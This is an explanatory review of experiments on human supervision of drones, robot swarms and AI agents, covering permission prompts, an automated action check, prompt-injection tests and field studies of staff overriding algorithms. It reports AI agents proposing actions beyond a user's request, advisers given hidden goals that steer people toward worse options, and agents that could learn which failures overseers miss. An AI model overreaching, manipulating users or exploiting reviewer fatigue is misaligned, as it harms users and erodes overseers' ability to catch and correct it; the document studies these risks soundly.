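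A system can also reduce the operator's load by slowing the machine down. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell slowed a drone when physiological signals showed that its operator was overloaded. Operators hit more targets and missed fewer weapon release points. This approach keeps the person involved but takes more time, so it is of little use when the drone must arrive at a fixed moment.

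### Approving a planner's schedules

A person can supervise more machines by approving a plan for the whole group instead of each action. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, in a simulation with two drones, a crewless boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. They divided the tasks among themselves by bidding and planned their own routes, but a new schedule took effect only when the operator approved it.

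The operator could also keep the old schedule, or ask the planner to fit in a particular task and see what would change. The operator could order a search of any area, and had to identify targets and approve every weapon launch. The planner could usually produce a new schedule every ten seconds, but the researchers held most of these schedules back so that operators received a prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Each operator worked for ten minutes at each rate.

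In 27 further sessions, one person approved every proposed schedule, typically within half a second, and never ordered a search. These sessions are an unusually good substitute for a machine-alone baseline, so comparing their results with the other operators' shows what human judgment added to the planning.

| Measure | Operators who changed about 30% of schedules, compared with approving everything |
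|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More at every prompt rate, by up to 50% |
| Tracking of targets already found | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped with searching, where the planner was weak. When a vehicle had spare time to search, it planned only four points ahead, because longer plans took too much computing. A person could look at the whole map and send vehicles to a distant, unsearched area. People did not measurably improve tracking, which depends on fast calculation, and the planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 percent of the time. If the planner could look further ahead, people might help less with searching too.

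Cummings and colleagues based the gain of up to 50 percent on only nine of their 31 participants, those who consistently followed the instruction to look at new schedules when prompted. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse than the nine. They might have done better or worse than the person who approved everything. An organisation that required all its staff to review a planner's schedules could therefore expect a smaller gain, and possibly a loss.

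The nine participants tended to have more experience of video games, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes to crewless vehicles. These differences matter for choosing and training operators, although the groups were too small to draw many conclusions from about soldiers in general.

### How often to ask

The nine operators searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds. They were busy only 44 percent of the time on average, so overload is an unlikely explanation. The vehicles searched when they had no other task, and frequent new schedules probably left less time for this.

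Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning can overload operators and lower the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the system's prompts and replanned frequently on their own initiative increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that most operators changed the rate of replan alerts when they could, moving towards their preferred rate whatever rate they started with. With more replanning, the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked them less well, so the best rate depends on which outcome matters more.

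Operators can also influence a planner by changing its goals. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, compared operators who could give the planner only one goal at a time with operators who could combine several. Those who could combine goals felt more confident, understood the situation better and changed the goals less often, but their missions did not go significantly better. Operators' confidence is therefore a poor measure of what their control adds, as it was for the people who adjusted a model's estimates of students' test results.

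A person's goals may also differ from those a planning algorithm is set to optimise. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forest and others, in which six people planned drone missions with an algorithm's help. The instructions emphasised valuable targets and short missions. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version in which people could not change the algorithm's goals. Interviews showed that people had also considered other factors, such as risk. Their changes to the goals may have been mistakes, or they may have improved something the researchers did not score.

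### Autonomy that people cannot follow

People need to know the reasons for a plan to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which Emilie Roth's team tested a system for controlling many drones. People could understand the computer's plans but not why it had made them, so they could not tell whether a plan was good or predict the effects of changing it. Approval by someone who cannot judge a plan gives little protection against a bad one, even if it satisfies a rule.

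In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) found a similar problem in a much simpler setting. In their Blocks World task, a person and a software agent fetched coloured blocks from a set of rooms in a given order. When the agent was more autonomous, the person had less to do but found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and to coordinate with it. Greater autonomy therefore did not simply improve performance.

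The fan-out formula omits this effect. In the formula, greater autonomy only lengthens neglect time, which always raises the number of machines a person can handle. But if the person no longer knows what a machine has been doing, each interaction takes longer because they must first find out. If neglect time doubled from 60 to 120 seconds and interaction time tripled from 10 to 30, fan-out would fall from 7 to 5.

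### Swarms

A person cannot approve each movement of a hundred robots. In a swarm, the robots follow simple rules and respond to their neighbours, and the person influences groups of them at once. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes one such system, which 31 people tried. The robots search a grid for a hidden target. A person can mark a dangerous cell so that all the robots avoid it, or swipe near a trapped robot to free it, though the swipe also pushes every other robot nearby. The person's workload depends mainly on the number of problems that arise, so fan-out in its usual form is not very informative about swarms.

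A single mistaken command to a swarm can affect many robots. *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012) compared human control with a simple unaided algorithm in simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots that had to gather objects. The algorithm did better in open areas, but people who selected groups of robots and gave them orders did better in complicated surroundings with many obstacles.

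As in the planner experiment, people improved the result when the algorithm could not deal with something in the surroundings, and made it worse when it could. Requiring a person to always steer the swarm would therefore help in some surroundings and do harm in others. Letting the person decide when to step in might work better, but only if they can recognise when the algorithm is performing poorly.

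Field exercises show that one person can direct a large group of robots outside a simulator. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams used swarms of flying and ground robots at army training sites built to resemble towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied a commander who directed around a hundred vehicles in the last exercise. Estimates of the commander's workload often passed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

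This demonstration shows that one commander can launch and direct a swarm of that size. It included no controlled comparison, so it does not show how the swarm would have performed with less human control or with a second commander. Completing the mission also does not mean that the commander would have noticed if a few of the hundred vehicles had done something wrong.

### Two reviewers

Skitka's pairs did no better at catching errors than people working alone. Skitka's students missed 41 percent of errors when their aid gave no alert. If two people each missed errors at that rate and checked independently, both would miss the same error only 17 percent of the time. But two people who watch the same instruments and rely on the same aid are likely to miss the same things, and each may leave the checking to the other.

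Even two independent reviewers do not always improve the result, because they also make more needless overrides. The effect depends on whether either can override the machine alone or both must agree. The table below assumes that the machine is right 97 percent of the time and uses the reviewer from the earlier examples, who catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 4 percent of its right answers.

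| Out of 1,000 cases | One reviewer | Two, either can override | Two, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| Right answers overturned | about 39 | about 76 | about 2 |
| Effect on correct answers | about −24 | about −54 | about +6 |
| Harm if a missed error counts ten times as much as a needless override | 189 | 151 | 227 |

Without any review, the harm would be 300. If all mistakes are equally bad, requiring two reviewers to agree before they override the machine gives the best result. If missed errors are ten times worse, it is better to let either reviewer override it alone. A rule that only requires two reviewers doesn't specify whether they must agree, which can matter more than having the second reviewer. If the two always make the same judgments, as people working side by side might, they do twice the work for the same result as one reviewer.

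### Teams that divide the work

A second person is more useful when the two do different jobs. Porat and colleagues compared one operator with a team that controlled the same number of vehicles, first with drones and then with ground vehicles. The team generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the areas they covered overlapped. In those cases, the single operator had the advantage because team members had to spend time coordinating.

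Handing over a drone, a camera or a target also has a drawback. Porat and colleagues note that people can lose their bearings and respond more slowly when they switch between sources of information. A team therefore benefits most if it can divide the work into parts that need few handovers.

Since the number of vehicles stayed the same, the team could give each one more attention. The comparison shows that extra people can improve performance, but not that sharing all the vehicles is the best way to use them. An organisation with two operators and six drones might do better to give each operator three drones than to have both supervise all six.

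Software can also decide who should deal with a problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs with a nursing robot, one next to it and the other operating it remotely through a screen. When the robot failed at something, an adaptive method chose which of them should fix it. With this method, pairs finished their tasks significantly faster and fixed more failures within the time limits set by their urgency. The study measured recovery only from failures that the robot had reported, so it did not test whether two people notice more of the errors that a machine fails to report.

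The table lists the main experiments by the number of people and machines.

| People and machines | Task | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 1 to 4 drones (Ruff's first experiment) | Finding targets | Manual control, approval or veto | Approval best |
| 1 person, 2 or 4 drones (Ruff's later experiments) | Supervising drones | Approval or veto | No difference; shorter veto times made performance worse |
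| 1 person, 4 drones (Mitchell and colleagues) | Attacking air defences | Text table, timeline, suggestions or veto | Veto had the shortest waits; suggestions worst when busy; no clear difference in wrong strikes |
| 1 person, 4 vehicles (Cummings and colleagues) | Searching, tracking and attacking | Approving or changing a planner's schedules | Up to 50% more targets found than by approving everything; no gain in tracking or attacking |
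| 1 person, up to 15 drones (Porat and colleagues) | Monitoring drones' condition | Moderate automation | Up to 15 monitored, but only 3 when also managing missions and cameras |
| 1 person, 50 to 200 robots (Kolling and colleagues) | Gathering objects | Human steering or an unaided algorithm | Algorithm better in open areas, people better among obstacles |
| 1 person, about 100 vehicles (OFFSET) | Missions at urban training sites | One commander directing a swarm | Missions completed despite frequent overload; no comparison without the commander |
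| 1 or 2 people, 1 simulated aircraft (Skitka) | Flying with an imperfect aid | Working alone or in pairs | Pairs made no fewer errors |
| 1 person or a team, same number of vehicles (Porat and colleagues) | Operating drones or ground vehicles | Working alone or dividing the work | Team usually better, except when tasks or areas overlapped |
| 2 people, 1 nursing robot (*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*) | Fixing the robot's failures | Software chooses who responds | Faster work and more failures fixed in time |

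## Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents

People who use AI agents face much the same choice as drone operators. They can approve each action, which keeps the agent waiting, or let it run and risk an action they would have stopped. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how well people review agents' actions. People stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands in one and 60 percent of unrequested actions in the other.

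### Permission prompts and the automated check

A coding agent writes and changes software by running commands on the user's computer. Most commands, such as those that read a file, are harmless, but some can delete data or send it elsewhere. When approval is required before action, the agent pauses and shows the command in a permission prompt, and the user allows or refuses it.

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts with an automated check as the default on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an AI model examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking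 the user for approval.

mvidmar explains in *The AI Architect* that the checking model is separate from the agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the contents of files, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. An operating-system barrier also confines the agent's changes to its working folder and blocks network access by default, which removes 84 percent of the remaining prompts.

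### A dangerous command in each session

To compare its automated check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also measured how many of the same dangerous commands the automated check would block.

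Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of disagreement (800 and 6), and the other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 percent of the commands that should have been stopped, and the check caught 89.0 percent. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone and 76 points more than people alone.

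People also helped least with the commands that the check missed. They refused only 5 percent of these, compared with 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6.

Even early in a session, people caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they caught only about 5 percent, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This fits earlier findings that people become less vigilant over time and tend to miss rare targets. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

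Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to remove prompts that annoy its users. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. If the commands in the test resembled the ones Anthropic designed the check to block, 89 percent is too high an estimate for other kinds of danger.

Tests by outside companies address part of this concern. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to expose the check's weaknesses. The check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models running with the check. However, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time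 even with no permission checks, so the models provided nearly all of the protection in that test.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant approvals but is not convinced that it is safe enough. He notes that it missed 11 percent of dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

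### Needless blocks

The tester study measured how often the check stops dangerous commands, but not how often it blocks harmless ones. For example, a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and missing it does 100 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. In 10,000 commands, the check would stop about 7.5 more dangerous ones than a person would, preventing as much harm as about 750 needless blocks would cause. The check would therefore lose its advantage only if its rate of wrongly blocking harmless commands were at least 7.5 percentage points higher than people's.

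The real rate of needless blocks is probably much lower. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block. If a session has 50 commands and seldom more than one block, the check stops about one command in 500, including those it is right to stop. Anthropic treats Gusto's figure as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified. Needless blocks also do fairly little harm when the agent can find another way to continue. They are therefore unlikely to reverse the result of the tester study, although the one-in-500 estimate relies on one customer that Anthropic, the seller, chose to feature.

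### How people use the prompts at work

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. If 99 of every 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they don't accept everything it proposes. But a user may reject a plan simply because they want something different, and noticing that is easier than spotting a dangerous command.

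Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Without the automated check, these users would often have no review, so comparing it only with people who read prompts understates its benefit.

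Anthropic also compared harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check.

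Users chose which mode to work in, so the difference may not be due to the check. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he goes back to approving each action when he works on production systems, which customers depend on. If other people do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work and would show more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good. The bias could also be in the other direction, because an agent that runs longer has more chances to do damage in each session. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged, so they are not rates of harm across all use.

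Self-selection also affects Anthropic's finding that users of the check on team and enterprise plans submit about 25 percent more code changes. People who produce a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they may have switched first. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by following the same employees over time. The employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, but that result covers the tools as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of fewer prompts.

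The reduction in waiting is clearer. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This lengthens the neglect time in the fan-out formula, so one person can run more agents. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, usually runs three or four sessions at once.

### People who supervised an assistant's day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The session took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for what the user had requested, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions,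 went beyond the request, which Yan calls overreach.

One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask, or never take the action. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

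| | Approving every action | AI model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who reviewed every action blocked 60 percent of those that went beyond the request, but they also refused about 6 percent of those that were within it. If all mistakes count equally, review at these rates improves outcomes only when less than about 91 percent of an assistant's proposals are within the request. For this assistant the figure was 61 percent, and review raised the share of correct outcomes to about 81 percent. The same people would do more harm than good with an assistant that overreached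 in only 5 percent of its actions.

The AI model was better than the people at recognising overreach. If the software had blocked the ten actions that the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach and three of the 11 requested actions. Instead, the software left the decision to people, who let nearly half of the overreach through.

### Why people stopped more than in the coding study

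The difference in error frequency probably doesn't explain most of the gap, even though errors were far more common in Yan's experiment and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Anthropic's testers caught only 17 percent early in a session, before a long run of harmless prompts could have dulled their attention. In Yan's experiment, groups that saw a larger share of overreach in their prompts did not stop more of it. But none of those groups faced rare errors, so a large effect at one error in 50 remains possible.

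Plain wording may have helped more. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language and named the data, recipient or amount, while a coding prompt shows a command that the user has to interpret. Plain wording still was not enough to make people refuse. Among participants asked to approve each action, 79 percent refused a public post about their travels, but only 12 percent refused a call to the airport to confirm their flight. The second figure is close to the testers' average for dangerous commands. Many participants may have welcomed the call, even though it went beyond their request.

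The most convincing explanation for the gap is the difference in tasks. Yan's participants only had to decide, while the testers had code to finish and each prompt interrupted them. This matches the earlier flight simulation, in which people detected failures efficiently when monitoring was their only job. Yan had also asked everyone beforehand whether an assistant should, for example, buy an extra they had not requested, so they knew what to look for. Low stakes cannot explain the gap, because neither group had anything real to lose.

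Neither experiment varied the wording or the task separately. In a coding study, researchers could vary the wording by giving half of the testers a plain description of each command, and vary the task by having some testers only review while others also write code.

### Why standing rules protected less

People who set standing rules stopped a smaller share of overreach than people who approved every action, by about 20 percentage points. The rules mostly postponed the decision until the agent asked, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "go ahead" for only 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went through, a person approved 133 at the time.

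The rules themselves did no harm on balance, since "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach and "go ahead" rules let 15 through. If people had approved the remaining 199 cases at the same rate as the group asked about every action, they would have stopped about 61 percent of overreach, almost exactly that group's rate. They stopped less because they approved more often when the assistant asked.

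Selection could explain part of this, because the most cautious people chose "never" and so received no prompts of that kind. But even if everyone who received no prompt for an action would have refused it, the group would still have approved 54 percent of overreach, compared with 40 percent among people asked to approve every action. People may also have taken prompts less seriously because they felt their rules had already protected them, but Yan's data are not enough to test this explanation.

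More decisive rules would have helped in at least one category. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants did not know which actions were coming, and asking each time must have seemed cautious. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control did not reliably indicate how much they stopped.

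Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, which weakens the randomisation. The first 94 participants, who were all randomly assigned, show the same pattern with a slightly larger gap. The disadvantage compared with the AI screen is less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As an alternative to "ask" for reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel the action instead of having to approve it.

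### Agents that shape expert judgment

Permission prompts help only if someone can recognise an action as wrong. Experts also choose between defensible options, where a reviewer has no error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis use a coding agent to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive. The specialists then recommended expanding or ending the programme. Their analysis involved four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists did not know it had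 been assigned a side.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Many of them may have had no preference without the agent, which gave its view first in 77 percent of the decisions. But when people had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60 percent switched. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

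The effect on the final recommendation was less clear. People were 17 percentage points more likely to give a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the options the agent favoured in the four choices about method were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61 percent. This exploratory analysis suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps that lead to it.

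Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55 percent of analyses done without the agent and 6 percent of those done with it, which were also faster. The whole difference can be attributed to the agent only if the two sets of analysts were otherwise alike, but these numbers would still give a manager good reason to use it.

When analysts follow the same agent, their manager loses an independent opinion. Two analysts who each choose at random between two equally good methods agree half of the time. If each instead follows the same agent's preference 86 percent of the time, they agree about 76 percent of the time, but the extra agreement is not additional evidence. In KIberblick, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so teams that use the same agent could easily mistake its repeated choices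 for a consensus.

Herdağdelen and colleagues had instructed their agent to take sides, so the effect may be larger than it would be with an agent that lays out both options. The specialists also worked on a single task with synthetic data in a subject they did not know. They might have resisted the agent more in their own field.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and others, in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. AI advisers with a hidden goal of promoting a clearly worse option raised the odds that people preferred one by roughly five to eight times. Between 76 and 87 percent of people still called the misleading advisers helpful. A user's satisfaction with an agent is therefore weak evidence that the user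 is overseeing it well.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures make each other worse. Users have to do their own work while judging actions that arrive faster than they can read them. They get tired and begin to approve actions out of habit. Over months they also lose skill, as Bainbridge warned.

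Training on users' approvals could make the agent harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. An agent could also learn which failures its users tend to miss.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue, since the testers' catch rate fell within a single session. The evidence for loss of skill is indirect. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers understood their work less well when they had AI help, except when they used the AI for explanations instead of handing work to it. People who understand less may catch fewer mistakes, but that needs a separate test. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and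 colleagues do not measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to overseeing agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's data partly support this argument, since many users have adapted by turning the approval prompts off. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because people still need the attention and skill to use them. They do not expect better-behaved agents to make oversight unnecessary soon, partly because training on users' ratings would build the users' lapses into the agents.

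They propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They also suggest planting errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining. An organisation could also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. No trial with AI agents has yet shown that any of these proposals helps reviewers catch a higher share of errors.

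Other remedies they list would, like Anthropic's check, reduce the number of decisions people make. Software would handle routine checks, and people would review a finished batch of work instead of every step. Reviewing plans is less reliable, because a study they cite found that experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan.

Even with fewer prompts, people still have a lot to read. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People must choose what to check, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An engineer who reads five commands of this kind a day, knowing what each could destroy, may catch far more than 14 percent of the dangerous ones. The tester study did not measure this, because its dangerous commands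 appeared without warning among routine prompts.

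## Field studies of staff who may override an algorithm

Many of the experiments described so far gave people little to lose and no information that the machine lacked. Employees who override an algorithm at work often have information about the case that the algorithm lacks, and their mistakes have real consequences. Yet in studies of hiring, stock control and bail, results were usually worse when people overrode the algorithm. Some judges, merchants and child-welfare workers did improve on it, and comparing their good overrides with the bad ones helps to explain when human judgment is useful.

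### Why workplace records can mislead

Workplace records show which decisions staff changed and how those decisions turned out. But comparing changed decisions with unchanged ones doesn't show whether the changes helped, because people tend to override an algorithm in unusual cases. Suppose a shop manager hears that a rival has halved its price for a toaster, and cuts the algorithm's order from 100 to 40. The toaster then sells badly. The records show an override with a poor result, although the algorithm's order would have left the shop with even more unsold toasters.

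Field data often also lack the outcome of the rejected option. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Suppose an algorithm and a judge would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten whom the algorithm would detain and detains ten whom it would release. Three of the ten released against its advice commit an offence. The court's records do not show how many of the ten detained against its advice would have done so. If five would have, the judge's changes prevented two offences overall, but if only one would have, they added two.

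The same gap affects other decisions. A firm doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a child-protection agency learns much less about families it decides not to visit.

Randomisation can help with both problems. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, every judge gets a similar mix of defendants, so differences in their results mostly reflect their decisions. A company can go further and block a random selection of overrides to see what happens without them. Researchers can also randomise whether staff see the algorithm's advice. In a trial that Wang and Baiocchi describe, judges saw the advice for randomly chosen defendants. The researchers who analysed the trial found no sign that advice on earlier cases affected later decisions, but accepted that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

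The default outcome also matters. At some companies, the algorithm's decision takes effect if the employee does nothing, so staff have a right to override it and can choose which cases to use that right on. Judges, recruiters and hotline workers must decide every case themselves, with advice from the algorithm. Their position is closer to a duty to approve, because they can't leave routine cases to the algorithm.

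### Staff who choose when to step in

Merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts could override a software tool's stock decisions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at the company in which these overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, even though the merchants chose which decisions to change.

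Merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, and worse with mature and declining ones. This is probably because the tool learns from past sales and a new part has little sales history, while a merchant may know which cars use the part and how many are on the road. If a part has sold steadily for ten years, its sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could therefore gain more by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing or banning them all.

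The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested overrides on a much larger scale. Each week its algorithm sets a discount for every product in every country. Category managers, who specialise in one type of clothing, can replace it with a deeper discount. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, three of whom worked for Zalando, report two experiments in which the company blocked managers' changes for randomly chosen groups of products.

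The first experiment covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the managers' changes that looked worst on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their changes raised prices by 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but raised profit by 237 percent. The profit figure exaggerates the gain because total profit under the managers' prices was probably small, with a loss on one group of these products and a profit on the other.

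The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every price change that managers proposed. They had proposed changes for about 7 percent of the prices. On these products, blocking raised prices by 14 percent and cut revenue by 38 percent, with no significant effect on profit. The average again combined opposite effects. Blocking the half of the changes predicted to do better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to raise it, though not by a statistically significant amount.

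Huelden and colleagues attribute the good overrides to managers' knowledge of fashion, which may let them notice a new trend before it appears in sales data. They attribute the bad ones mainly to managers setting one discount for all countries, while the algorithm sets a different one for each. For example, a manager who realises that a style of boot is going out of fashion may be right to cut its price in Germany but wrong to cut it in Finland, where it still sells well. Consistent with this, blocking the managers' changes made prices vary more between countries.

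These experiments compare the machine with and without human overrides on similar products, which few field studies can do. Their main weakness is that they were short. Managers sometimes lower prices to clear excess stock, and two weeks may be too short to show the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season.

A two-week average can also miss rare pricing disasters. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions unsupervised algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of products at £0.01, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person would notice such prices at once, but a fixed limit would also stop them. Zalando's algorithm already has limits on discounts and week-to-week price changes. Huelden and colleagues suggest that people can add value by going beyond these limits when they have a good reason, while the profit prediction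 guards against their mistakes.

Sales forecasts are easier to study than stock or prices, because both the software's forecast and the person's version can be compared with actual sales. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Manual changes improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to help, probably because planners had a specific reason for them, such as a promotion the software didn't know about. Small changes often made the forecast worse, and may have been little more than tinkering. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

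### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

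The researchers mainly measured success by how long workers stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, even though the firms had paid for weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites before and after they adopted it. The test increased the time workers stayed by about a quarter.

To measure how far a manager departed from the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted every pair in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number possible with those applicants and jobs. Suppose two greens and two yellows apply for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each creates one such pair. Hiring both yellows would create four, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 25 percent. The average exception rate in the study was 22 percent.

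Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 to 7 percent less time in the job. The test also lengthened employment less at sites with more exceptions, by about 9 percent at a site one standard deviation above the average exception rate, compared with about a quarter at an average site.

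This pattern alone doesn't show that the exceptions were mistakes. A manager may have seen that one month's greens were unusually weak, or the greens may have refused job offers, which the data did not record. Hoffman and colleagues therefore restricted one analysis to groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where refusals are less likely to explain an exception, and found a similar result.

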